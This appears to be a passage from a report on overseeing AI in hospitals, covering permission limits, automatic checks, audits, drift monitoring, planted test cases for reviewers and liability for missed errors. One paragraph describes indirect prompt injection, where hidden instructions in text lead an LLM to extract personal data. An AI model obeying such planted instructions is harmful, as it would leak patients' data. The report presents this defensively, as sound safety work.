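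An error that does little harm once can do a lot when software repeats it. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) gives two British examples from ordinary IT. A failure in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women, and faulty mapping of medical codes in QRisk2, a calculator of heart disease and stroke risk, affected 270,000 people. A clerk checking one record at a time would have been unlikely to notice either fault. Any replacement for item-by-item checking therefore has to catch both single mistakes and faults that affect thousands of people.

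Official guidance differs on how much checking is enough. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition of health systems and technology companies, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, but says that tools for administrative or documentation tasks "can be checked periodically". NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to have users review and approve every output of an AI scribe before anyone acts on it. The English rule is better for clinical notes, because researchers have found omissions and wrong abbreviations in AI drafts. Periodic checks are enough for reminders if other controls are in place.

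### Limits on reading, writing and sending

A hospital can restrict what the software can do. Reminder software needs only a name, a phone number and an appointment time. Without access to diagnoses, it can't reveal one in a text message that a relative might see. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend applying the "minimum necessary" standard from US privacy law, restricting access to patient data and regularly auditing the access logs.

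Limits on what an AI system can write to records matter most when other systems reuse the output. A scribe that can only save a draft is less dangerous than one that can add an allergy to a patient's permanent record. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether staff control what a scribe writes into other systems. It also requires suppliers to build in safeguards against use beyond the product's intended purpose, because a doctor can prompt an LLM-based scribe to suggest a diagnosis even if nobody has validated it for that use.

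Restricting an AI system's ability to send messages also reduces the damage from attacks. NHS England warns of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an LLM will read, for example to extract personal data. Software that sorts incoming messages but cannot send any has no direct way to pass that data to an outsider.

These limits can make the software less safe if the hospital sets them carelessly. For example, a program needs Marsh's kidney result to draft a reply about ibuprofen. A hospital that blocks access to laboratory results should also stop the program from answering questions about medicines.

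### Automatic checks

A program can apply fixed rules to all 10,000 items, however busy the staff are. Each example rule below is listed with an error it would miss.

| Check | Example of a rule | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The phone number has the right number of digits | A valid number that belongs to someone else |
| Identity | Name, date of birth and record number match | A false diagnosis in the right patient's record |
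| Date | The appointment is in the future, on a day the clinic is open | The wrong Tuesday |
| Dose | The amount is within the usual range for the drug | A normal dose of the wrong drug |
| Code | The billing code exists and fits the patient's age and sex | A valid code for a disease the patient does not have |

Such rules find impossible entries more easily than plausible but false ones. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors collected by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A dose check would miss this if the dose suited both drugs, but a comparison with the prescription would find it. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A program could catch that omission only with a separate list of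 the actions agreed in the consultation.

Researchers are also building programs that compare whole documents with the patient's record. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes one that splits a summary into single statements, checks each against the record and labels it "Supported" or "Not Supported". A clinician checked the labels, and experts assessed 104 summaries. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a program that works out which date each part of a note refers to, picks out the relevant clinical facts and looks for them in the record's structured tables. Trained annotators labelled 105 notes with the correct answers for testing it.

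Both programs start from the text, so they are better suited to finding contradictions and unsupported statements than omissions. When the text and the table disagree, the mistake may be in the table, so someone still has to decide which is right.

Even an imperfect automated check can greatly reduce how much staff have to read. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents contain an error, and a program flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff would read the 650 flagged documents, 160 of which contain errors. At 90 seconds each, that takes about 16 hours, compared with 250 hours to read all 10,000. The other 40 documents with errors would go out unread, which may be acceptable for routine letters but not for instructions about insulin.

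### Links from each fact to its source

After the editing study described earlier, NYU Langone linked every fact in AI-written summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a summary contains 25 facts, and finding each one takes 30 seconds by searching and five seconds by following a link, a full check takes about two minutes instead of twelve and a half.

A link to a source saves less time if it opens a ten-page document. Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Verifiable by Construction* that citations from current systems often point to broad texts that a hurried clinician cannot check efficiently. They tested whether 14 LLMs could support their answers to 222 invented clinical questions with exact quotations from medical guidelines. Each model had to cite a source for every factual claim and quote a passage that fully supported it.

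A program can confirm that a quotation is exact by searching for the same words in the source. It is harder to establish whether the quotation supports the claim. For example, a radiologist's report that says "no evidence of pneumonia" contains the words "evidence of pneumonia", so a program that only matched words would wrongly accept them as proof of pneumonia.

Links don't show what the software left out, and if the original note is wrong, they only confirm that the software copied it correctly. NYU planned a randomised trial of its tool, but comparing clinicians with and without the tool would not isolate the effect of the links.

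### Delay and undo

Administrative software can delay its actions to allow time to catch errors. A reminder about next week's appointment can wait an hour in a queue without inconveniencing anyone, and a billing department can hold claims until the end of the day. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that time. For example, an alarm could go off when the queue holds 4,000 reminders instead of the usual 450.

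The hospital can also release a few items first, which is a good way to catch widespread faults but not rare ones. If a fault affects one reminder in 20, the first 100 reminders are more than 99% likely to include at least one bad one. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%.

An undo button works for actions inside the hospital's own systems. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment if nobody has taken the slot, but they can't take back a message a patient has already read. Before relying on undo, the hospital should consider what people may already have done because of the action. The argument for delay and undo is based on reasoning and arithmetic, not on hospital trials.

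### Rules that send an item to a clinician

Some items should go to a clinician even if they pass every automatic check. Escalation rules identify these items by what they contain, such as symptoms, a question about medication or a refusal of care. They differ from deferral, described earlier, which depends on the software's confidence.

Refusals are the easiest of these to detect. An insurer's software records its recommendation in a fixed field, so a simple rule can send every proposed refusal to a clinician, as asymmetric automation requires. Medicines are harder to detect because patients mention them in free text. A program can search for brand and generic names but may miss "my water tablet". Symptoms are harder still, because a rule that searches for "chest pain" will not find "it feels like someone is sitting on me".

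### Sampling audits

An audit estimates how many errors get past the other controls. Suppose auditors check 300 random items from a month's 10,000 and find no errors. If 1% of items were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100 errors a month.

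This limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked, provided that none of them was wrong and the sample is a small part of the total. To bring the limit down to ten errors a month, the auditors would have to check about 2,600 of the 10,000 items without finding a mistake. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every error they see. If they notice only 60%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate as high as about 1.7%.

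Random sampling is particularly poor at finding rare, severe errors. If five of the 10,000 items contain an error that could seriously injure someone, a random sample of 300 will miss all five about 86% of the time.

The hospital can do much better if it knows where such errors are likely. Suppose 400 of the items mention blood thinners, and four of the five severe errors are among them. If auditors check 300 of those 400, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. But because they chose these items for their risk, the hospital still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and to catch problems nobody predicted.

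NHS England recommends ongoing audits of clinical documentation. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise checking administrative tools periodically but let the hospital choose the sample size, so a manager could follow their advice by checking 20 items a year.

### Decision records

When someone questions a decision months later, the patient's record, the rules and the software may all have changed. A decision record preserves the data used at the time, the rule or policy applied, the model version, the software's recommendation, and what any reviewer then did.

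Suppose Marsh's insurer refuses her follow-up scan on 3 March because the file contains no radiologist's recommendation. The X-ray report with it arrives on 4 March. In May, a doctor reviewing her appeal sees the report in the file and concludes that the software overlooked it. The decision record would show that the report was missing on 3 March, so the fault lay in how the clinic's documents reached the insurer. If the report had been there, the insurer would need to fix the software instead.

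Running the request through the software again may not reproduce the original output, because the developer may have updated the model and an LLM can give different answers to the same input. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendors tell hospitals about model changes, which would let hospitals compare errors before and after an update. But a decision record shows only the input and output, not why the LLM produced a particular sentence.

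Hospitals that use AI scribes have to decide how much of the recorded audio to keep. If a hospital deletes the audio once the doctor signs the note, an auditor cannot check whether the scribe left something out, but keeping every recording means protecting far more sensitive data. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps the audio, transcripts, users' actions and final outputs for review and audit. A hospital could keep all the audio for a few weeks, audit a sample during that time, and then delete the rest.

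### Appointment reminders

An appointment reminder needs no individual review if the software reads only the appointment list and fills in a fixed template, and the reminder passes the checks on identity and date. A clinician should approve any template that contains medical instructions, such as when to stop eating before an operation. Patients can confirm or cancel by pressing a button, but staff need to read free-text replies. "Please cancel Thursday, I'm too breathless to get out" reports a symptom, and an automatic cancellation would remove the visit at which a doctor might have noticed the problem.

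Some mistakes in administrative messages come from the records used to write them. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated record contained a false diagnosis of diabetes. The invitation could have had the right name, date and clinic and still been sent in error. The record also included a fake hospital address, which a program could have caught by checking it against an official list. A person should confirm a new diagnosis before it triggers an invitation.

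An unsent invitation is even harder to notice. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) reported that some people had not been invited to cancer screening because of an error in how GP practices had registered them. An audit of sent invitations would not have found these people. The hospital or screening service has to compare its list of people invited with an independent list of those who should have been, and have someone investigate the differences.

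### Billing codes

Software that proposes billing codes can link each code to the sentence in the note that supports it. Fixed rules can reject codes that do not exist or that contradict each other. The billing department can then hold the claims for a day, send the unusual ones to a coder and audit a sample of the rest.

A coder should review expensive claims and any code for a disease that is new to the patient's record. If the code will also enter the list of diagnoses that doctors use, a clinician should confirm it. In the QRisk2 failure, for example, faulty codes fed into estimates of patients' health risks. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether users can review the clinical codes that a scribe generates.

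Reviewing claims one at a time will not reveal a gradual shift towards higher charges. Suppose the share of visits billed at the highest level rises from 20% to 26% after the software is introduced. Over 10,000 visits, that is 600 extra high-level bills, each of which may look defensible. A manager has to compare the totals with those from before launch and ask coders to examine a sample of the additional bills. The old codes may have been too low, so the increase alone does not prove the software is wrong.

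### Sorting patient messages

Sorting patient messages can affect care even though it looks administrative, because a mistake can leave an emergency unread. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California has used software for this since May 2022. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* reports that the software labels messages and directs them to clerical staff, medical assistants, pharmacists or physicians. Its developers trained it on more than 20,000 messages that experienced nurses had annotated. Using software to choose who reads a message is safer than using it to decide whether anyone reads the message at all. The study examined the content of the messages and did not measure how many urgent ones went to the wrong person.

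The best available test of emergency detection gave much less encouraging results. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, such as a heart problem or a mental health crisis, and the researchers counted 165 that did.

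| Method | Hazards found (of 165) | Messages flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 10 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 153 |
| Simple statistical model, set to flag widely | 141 | 729 |
| Any two of the 13 tools flag the message | 155 | 878 |

The keyword rules missed 94% of the hazards. GPT-5.5, the best-performing LLM, missed two-thirds of them despite instructions to put safety first and escalate when in doubt.

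The last two methods met the researchers' target of finding at least 80% of hazards, but only because they flagged most of the messages. The statistical model flagged 73% of messages and found 85% of the hazards, while reading a random 73% would be expected to find 73% of them. About 4% of the messages the model did not flag contained a hazard, compared with 8% of all messages. The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the model's threshold using the same messages they used to evaluate it.

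GPT-5.5 found 85% of the hazards in 41 messages written by physicians, but only 32% in messages from real patients. When the researchers also gave it similar messages with the correct answers, its detection rate rose to 100% on the physicians' messages but fell to 26% on the real ones. Real patients used colloquial language three times as often as the physicians did. A hospital therefore needs to test sorting software on its own patients' messages before relying on a vendor's results.

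The figures may not apply to every clinic. These patients were unusually ill, averaging about four emergency department visits a year, and Basu and colleagues left out messages only about scheduling, billing or refills. The study also did not test the medical assistants who usually read messages first, so it can't show whether the software does worse than they do.

For now, the software is better suited to deciding which messages staff read first. GPT-5.5 flagged 15% of messages, and those contained a third of the hazards. If staff read the flagged messages at once and the others the same day, the patients whose hazards were flagged get help sooner. The unflagged messages contain the other two-thirds of the hazards, so someone still has to read them promptly, and receptionists need an easy way to pass a message to a nurse.

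*Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* suggests automating replies about scheduling, refills and insurance, but says the safety of AI sorting needs testing in live settings. Refill requests are poorly suited to full automation because they may require a clinical decision, as Utah's medical board argued about renewals.

### What certificates and guidance cover

Most of the controls above are recommendations. The message study measured accuracy on real messages, and researchers have used stored documents to test automatic comparison with the record. The official advice on permissions, audits and vendor notices does not include trials showing how much harm these measures prevent.

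The Joint Commission's voluntary certificate does not fill that gap. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but does not validate individual AI products. CHAI's playbooks, released in May 2026, came out of workshops with health AI leaders, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). CHAI also has a tool that helps hospitals rate a system as low, medium or high risk before deployment. CHAI (2026) says working groups "stress-tested" the tool on scenarios such as patient scheduling and ambient scribes. This may have made the tool more practical, but it does not measure how many errors systems make in use.

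In England, suppliers certify themselves for the national registry of AI scribes, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A scribe intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions must also meet medical device rules, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*.

### Administrative and diagnostic AI compared

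The word "administrative" covers software with very different risks, so the table divides that software into two groups. The last two rows are recommendations based on the evidence so far, except for the legal requirements for devices.

| | Routine administrative AI | Administrative AI that can affect care | Diagnostic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Reminders, most billing codes | Message sorting, clinical notes, coverage decisions | Image readers, sepsis alerts, treatment advice |
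| Worst plausible harm | Missed routine visit, wrong bill | Death or lasting injury, usually through delay or a later decision | Death or lasting injury |
| Reversibility | Usually reversible | Staff can correct the record or decision, but not harm already done | Often irreversible |
| Time to harm | Days or weeks | Minutes to months | Minutes to years |
| Suitable review | Automatic checks, staged release, random and targeted audits | A person reads each message, approves each note and decides each refusal, with access to the original information | A clinician judges each case with independent information, unless strong evidence supports leaving some cases to the software |
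| Evidence required before launch | Trial run on past data, including a check for people the system leaves out | Test on local messages or records against independently established answers, with severe errors and patient groups reported separately | Authorisation where device rules require it, accuracy in similar patients, and a comparison of clinicians with and without the AI |

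## Monitoring after launch and responsibility for missed errors

The evidence a hospital collects before launch may no longer apply if the software, equipment or patients change. A change in a model's accuracy after launch is called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that drift can happen even if nobody modifies the model, because the patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems or data from other software can change. For example, a new scanner might produce darker images, or a laboratory might start to report a result in different units.

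### What one reviewer cannot see

Suppose five hospitals use the same software to find fractures on X-rays. Each hospital sees 200 patients with fractures a month, and the software misses 5% of the fractures. Then one hospital replaces its X-ray machines, and the software's miss rate there rises to 10%.

A radiologist who reads 20 of that hospital's fractures a month would see about two misses instead of one, and would have no reason to find that unusual. The whole hospital would have about 20 misses instead of ten, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 300.

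If managers look only at the combined figures for all five hospitals, they see about 60 misses instead of 50. Chance alone would produce that many about one month in 12, so they could easily dismiss the increase. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, one generation of equipment or one group of patients. The hospitals therefore need to break down their results by site, machine, software version and patient group.

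Reviewers may also treat a cluster of related errors as unrelated mistakes, as most participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done. If ten radiologists each correct two errors after a software update, someone has to look at the 20 errors together before anyone suspects the update.

### From baseline to correction

Monitoring starts with a baseline. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends running a tool silently alongside usual care so the hospital can measure the tool's accuracy on local patients before it influences any decision. If the fracture software missed 50 of 1,000 fractures during the silent run, the baseline miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8% to 6.5%.

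After launch, the hospital needs outcome data to learn which of the AI's outputs were wrong. Later scans and patients who return in pain provide better evidence than the radiologist's report, because the radiologist may have missed the same fracture as the AI. This evidence takes weeks to arrive. Outcomes can also mislead. If a sepsis alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital may record a useful alert as a false alarm.

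Hospitals often can't rely on developers for outcome data. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. He linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to evaluations of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. The search may have missed trials that did not name the product, but not enough to explain most of the gap.

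The hospital then chooses an alarm threshold. With 200 fractures a month and a 5% baseline miss rate, it expects ten misses. The table compares two possible thresholds.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm each month if the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 14 misses | About one every eight months | 94% |
| 17 misses | About one every three and a half years | 79% |

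The lower threshold detects trouble sooner but causes more false alarms. Tracking results separately for each group also increases the number of false alarms. If the hospital tracked 20 groups of this size and used the higher threshold for each, it would get at least one false alarm in about 38% of months. It is therefore sensible to examine the cases behind an alarm first, unless the errors are dangerous enough to justify stopping the software at once.

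*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* recommends deciding in advance what will trigger retraining, restriction or withdrawal. Managers who wait for an alarm will have to decide when the department already depends on the software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to stop a high-risk system, but a hospital must also decide who has the authority to do so at night or at the weekend. The hospital may need to suspend the software only at the site with the new machines. Staff there must then be able to work without it, which may be harder if they have lost the habit of searching unaided.

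Besides correcting the software, the hospital should have someone re-examine the X-rays taken since the new machines arrived, because some patients may have gone home with an untreated fracture. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises hospitals to give each model update a version number, test it against criteria set in advance, record who approved it and be able to return to the old version. The corrected software also needs a new baseline.

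*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which concerns AI coaching between therapy sessions, lists signs that monitoring leads to improvement, including changed decision thresholds, changed AI responses, and growing agreement between automated and human evaluations. The last sign is ambiguous because human evaluators may have started to defer to the automated score.

Few researchers have tested which monitoring methods work best. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and varied. The steps above follow from statistics and expert advice, and hospitals have little evidence on how much harm those steps prevent.

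### Test cases for reviewers

A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. The table shows two invented departments that each change 20 of 1,000 outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 18 | 15 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
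| Errors after review | 4 | 90 |

The hospital can tell the two departments apart by adding test cases, which are outputs with known errors, to the reviewer's normal queue. The reviewer would catch about 18 of 20 test cases in Department A and about three of 20 in Department B.

The results also help to estimate how often the software is wrong. In the notation used earlier, e is the software's error rate, d is the detection rate and w is the rate of wrongful override. The override rate equals e·d + (1 − e)·w, which can be rearranged as:

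e = (override rate − w) / (d − w)

For Department B, d is 15% and w is about 0.56%, which gives an error rate of 10%. To estimate w, the hospital must also include cases it knows to be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who changed everything would appear to have a perfect record.

The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, so the hospital should copy mistakes that its own software has made. Planted errors must also be rare, because frequent errors would keep reviewers unusually alert. If a nurse checks 60 drafted messages a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, it takes about 33 working days to test the nurse on 20 of them. If the nurse caught 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 39% to 78%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish the two departments above, but not to rank individual nurses.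 The software must also prevent any test message the nurse approves from reaching a patient.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

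Asking reviewers how carefully they check is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, four of 65 radiologists agreed that they looked less thoroughly at a scan the AI had labelled negative. That count may be accurate, but radiologists may not notice when they check less carefully.

### How often oversight continues after launch

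*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. The reviewers published a six-point governance checklist covering design to maintenance.

Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. A paper about a model's accuracy may not mention a committee that meets monthly to discuss it, and a study may end before routine monitoring begins. Twelve studies are also a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to about 22% of such studies reporting one.

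Some projects do collect feedback or monitor AI systems after launch. According to *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, the RAPIDx AI trial team collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment and adapted the software's features to each site. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system inside a live health record that combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring. The paper describes such implementations as rare and identifies no earlier one that combined all these parts. Published examples of formal, continuing oversight therefore seem uncommon, but it is unknown how many hospitals do it without publishing.

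### Whom jurors and patients blame

If a reviewer misses an error and a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the review was adequate. Researchers from Brown University, Seton Hall University and Penn State tested how jurors might judge this in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal.

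In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care in the single-reading version, compared with 53% in the two-reading version. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

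The two versions differed in the number of readings and their order, so jurors may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for looking twice. They also judged a short written case, without lawyers or other jurors. The AI was right in both versions, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

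Even with two readings, more than half of the participants blamed the radiologist, and the patient's injury was the same in both versions. A hospital could therefore adopt the two-reading procedure because it looks better in court, without knowing whether it prevents mistakes. Judging first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment or in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

In two studies, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*) found that people held the hospital more responsible when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. Participants also said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

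The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, says the findings show the importance of "visible and meaningful physician oversight". The studies measured how people reacted to descriptions of events, and people can react only to what they are told about a review. A patient can learn that a doctor discussed the AI's advice, but has no way to know how often the doctor catches the AI's errors. Hospitals therefore have a stronger incentive to make review visible than to make it effective.

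### The cost of disagreeing with AI

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The specialist thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. The table shows the four possible results.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, and the doctor is unlikely to face blame |
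| Doctor overrides the AI | The diagnosis is late, and the record shows that the doctor dismissed a warning | The patient avoids a biopsy, and the doctor has to document and justify the decision |

Suppose that two of every 100 such lumps are cancer. A doctor who overrode the AI's flag on all 100 would spare 98 people a biopsy and delay two diagnoses. Whether that trade-off is good for patients is a medical question, but the doctor's legal risk comes almost entirely from the two delays. Following the AI is therefore legally safer for the doctor, even when overriding it would be better for patients.

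Grayson Baird, a researcher on the juror experiment, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays for them. In the teleradiology survey, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Most did not report this worry, so it is probably one influence among several. It could also help explain the override rate, because a reviewer who notices an error may leave it alone.

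When the AI calls a scan normal, however, the lower risk of liability can give a radiologist less reason to search it. In earlier research with the same brain-bleed case, the team found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing the bleed if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had flagged it.

The same team found that jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. This is reasonable, because dismissing a flag looks less careless if 98 in 100 flags are false. A hospital that monitors its software could give the court the error rate for its own patients. But its records could also show that managers knew about a problem and left the software running. Fear of litigation may therefore discourage the monitoring that would help clinicians defend a sound decision.

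### Who should answer for a missed error

US medical boards place responsibility on the physician. A 2024 policy from their national federation, quoted by Ashoo, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify their decisions. A guide from Australia's health department similarly makes the clinician responsible for confirming that records are accurate and complete, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*.

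This rule gives an injured patient an identifiable person to hold responsible, and it stops a doctor from blaming the software for a decision the doctor could have changed. Many junior doctors seem to accept it. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, a small survey, 38% of respondents thought the clinician alone should be responsible for an adverse event involving AI. Most of the others divided responsibility between the clinician and the hospital or developer, and none chose the developer alone.

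But holding doctors responsible does not give them information that the software doesn't show. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, by the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society, says that physicians remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI even though they cannot always see how a system may fail. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced for a software vendor, reports that the AMA's proposed framework would make an AI system's authority depend on evidence, defined conditions of use and clear accountability.

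Ashoo, a physician, points out that properly checking an LLM's advice means confirming that its sources exist, that it has interpreted them correctly and that its conclusion suits the patient. The last two steps may require the doctor to repeat most of the work. If the hospital has planned its rota on the assumption that the software saves that time, the doctor is responsible for a check without having enough time to do it.

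Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot both care for patients and act as the "final guarantors" of complex software. The experiments with planted errors support them, since even trained physicians accepted wrong advice. Clinicians can still reduce errors, even though they cannot guarantee that none get through. Radiologists in MASAI removed most of the false alarms among the highest-risk mammograms, and intensive-care physicians stopped most extreme doses.

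In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human review is more often symbolic than protective. They write that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the software, and that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups. They propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, letting communities suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability to the organisations that design and deploy AI.

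Calling human review "symbolic" is fair for some arrangements but not all. The description fits Cigna's 1.2-second reviews much better than it fits breast screening. Of the proposals, transferring liability to the hospital has the clearest rationale, because the hospital sets the workload and is the only party that can combine results from thousands of patients. This would not necessarily improve care, since a hospital that bears all the liability might order clinicians to follow every AI warning, which would increase unnecessary tests.

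*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would reduce the reliance on clinicians. He first wants hospitals to give reviewers clear, limited tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI works safely with little clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples after launch. Such systems could help places with few doctors, where requiring constant review may leave patients with no care.

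Retinopathy screening shows that this can work for a narrow task, but judging by Lunde's figures, few products appear to have the evidence it would require. Price's own example of a design flaw also complicates his proposal. One algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. Autonomous software would therefore need testing in each new setting, and the random audits he proposes would still miss many rare, severe errors. He acknowledges that many small hospitals lack the staff and expertise for local oversight, so a regional or national body would probably have to do much of the testing and monitoring for them.

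The technology leaders on the Becker's Hospital Review panel, who doubted that people can check everything, reached a similar conclusion. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine called relying on human review as the main defence "not sustainable". Their hospitals would save money if regulators required less review, but the limit they describe is real. At Jefferson Health, software searches the past year's MRI scans for signs of neurological disease, and the team is too small to follow up everything it finds. Before launching a tool, Stanford tries to calculate how many extra specialists it will require.

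A shortage of reviewers does not determine who should be responsible for missed errors. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* distinguishes four things that people often confuse: legal liability, the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to buy and monitor software carefully, and the vendor's duty to supply accurate software and explain updates. It describes a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

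Confusion about who has checked an X-ray can also arise before anything goes wrong. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors felt able to trust the software's first assessment because a radiologist would check every X-ray. If the radiologist also relies on the software, each doctor may believe that someone else has checked the X-ray independently.

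*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* offers a better principle, that organisations should not hold clinicians accountable without giving them the means to exercise that responsibility. It also recommends that investigators reconstruct the whole sequence of events instead of asking only whether the model was right. The table applies these recommendations to the drafted reply that wrongly told Ellen Marsh she could take ibuprofen. Courts may divide responsibility differently.

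| What the investigation finds | Who had the means to prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| The nurse had time, saw the kidney result and sent the draft anyway | The nurse |
| The nurse had 30 seconds per message and the result was on another screen | The hospital |
| An update stopped the software from reading kidney results, and the vendor told nobody | The vendor |
| Audits had found similar errors for two months, and managers left the software running | The hospital |

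More than one row can apply. To determine which ones do, an investigator needs the software version, the information on the nurse's screen, the time the nurse spent on the message and the earlier audit results. If the hospital kept only a record of the nurse's approval, the investigator can't tell the four cases apart.
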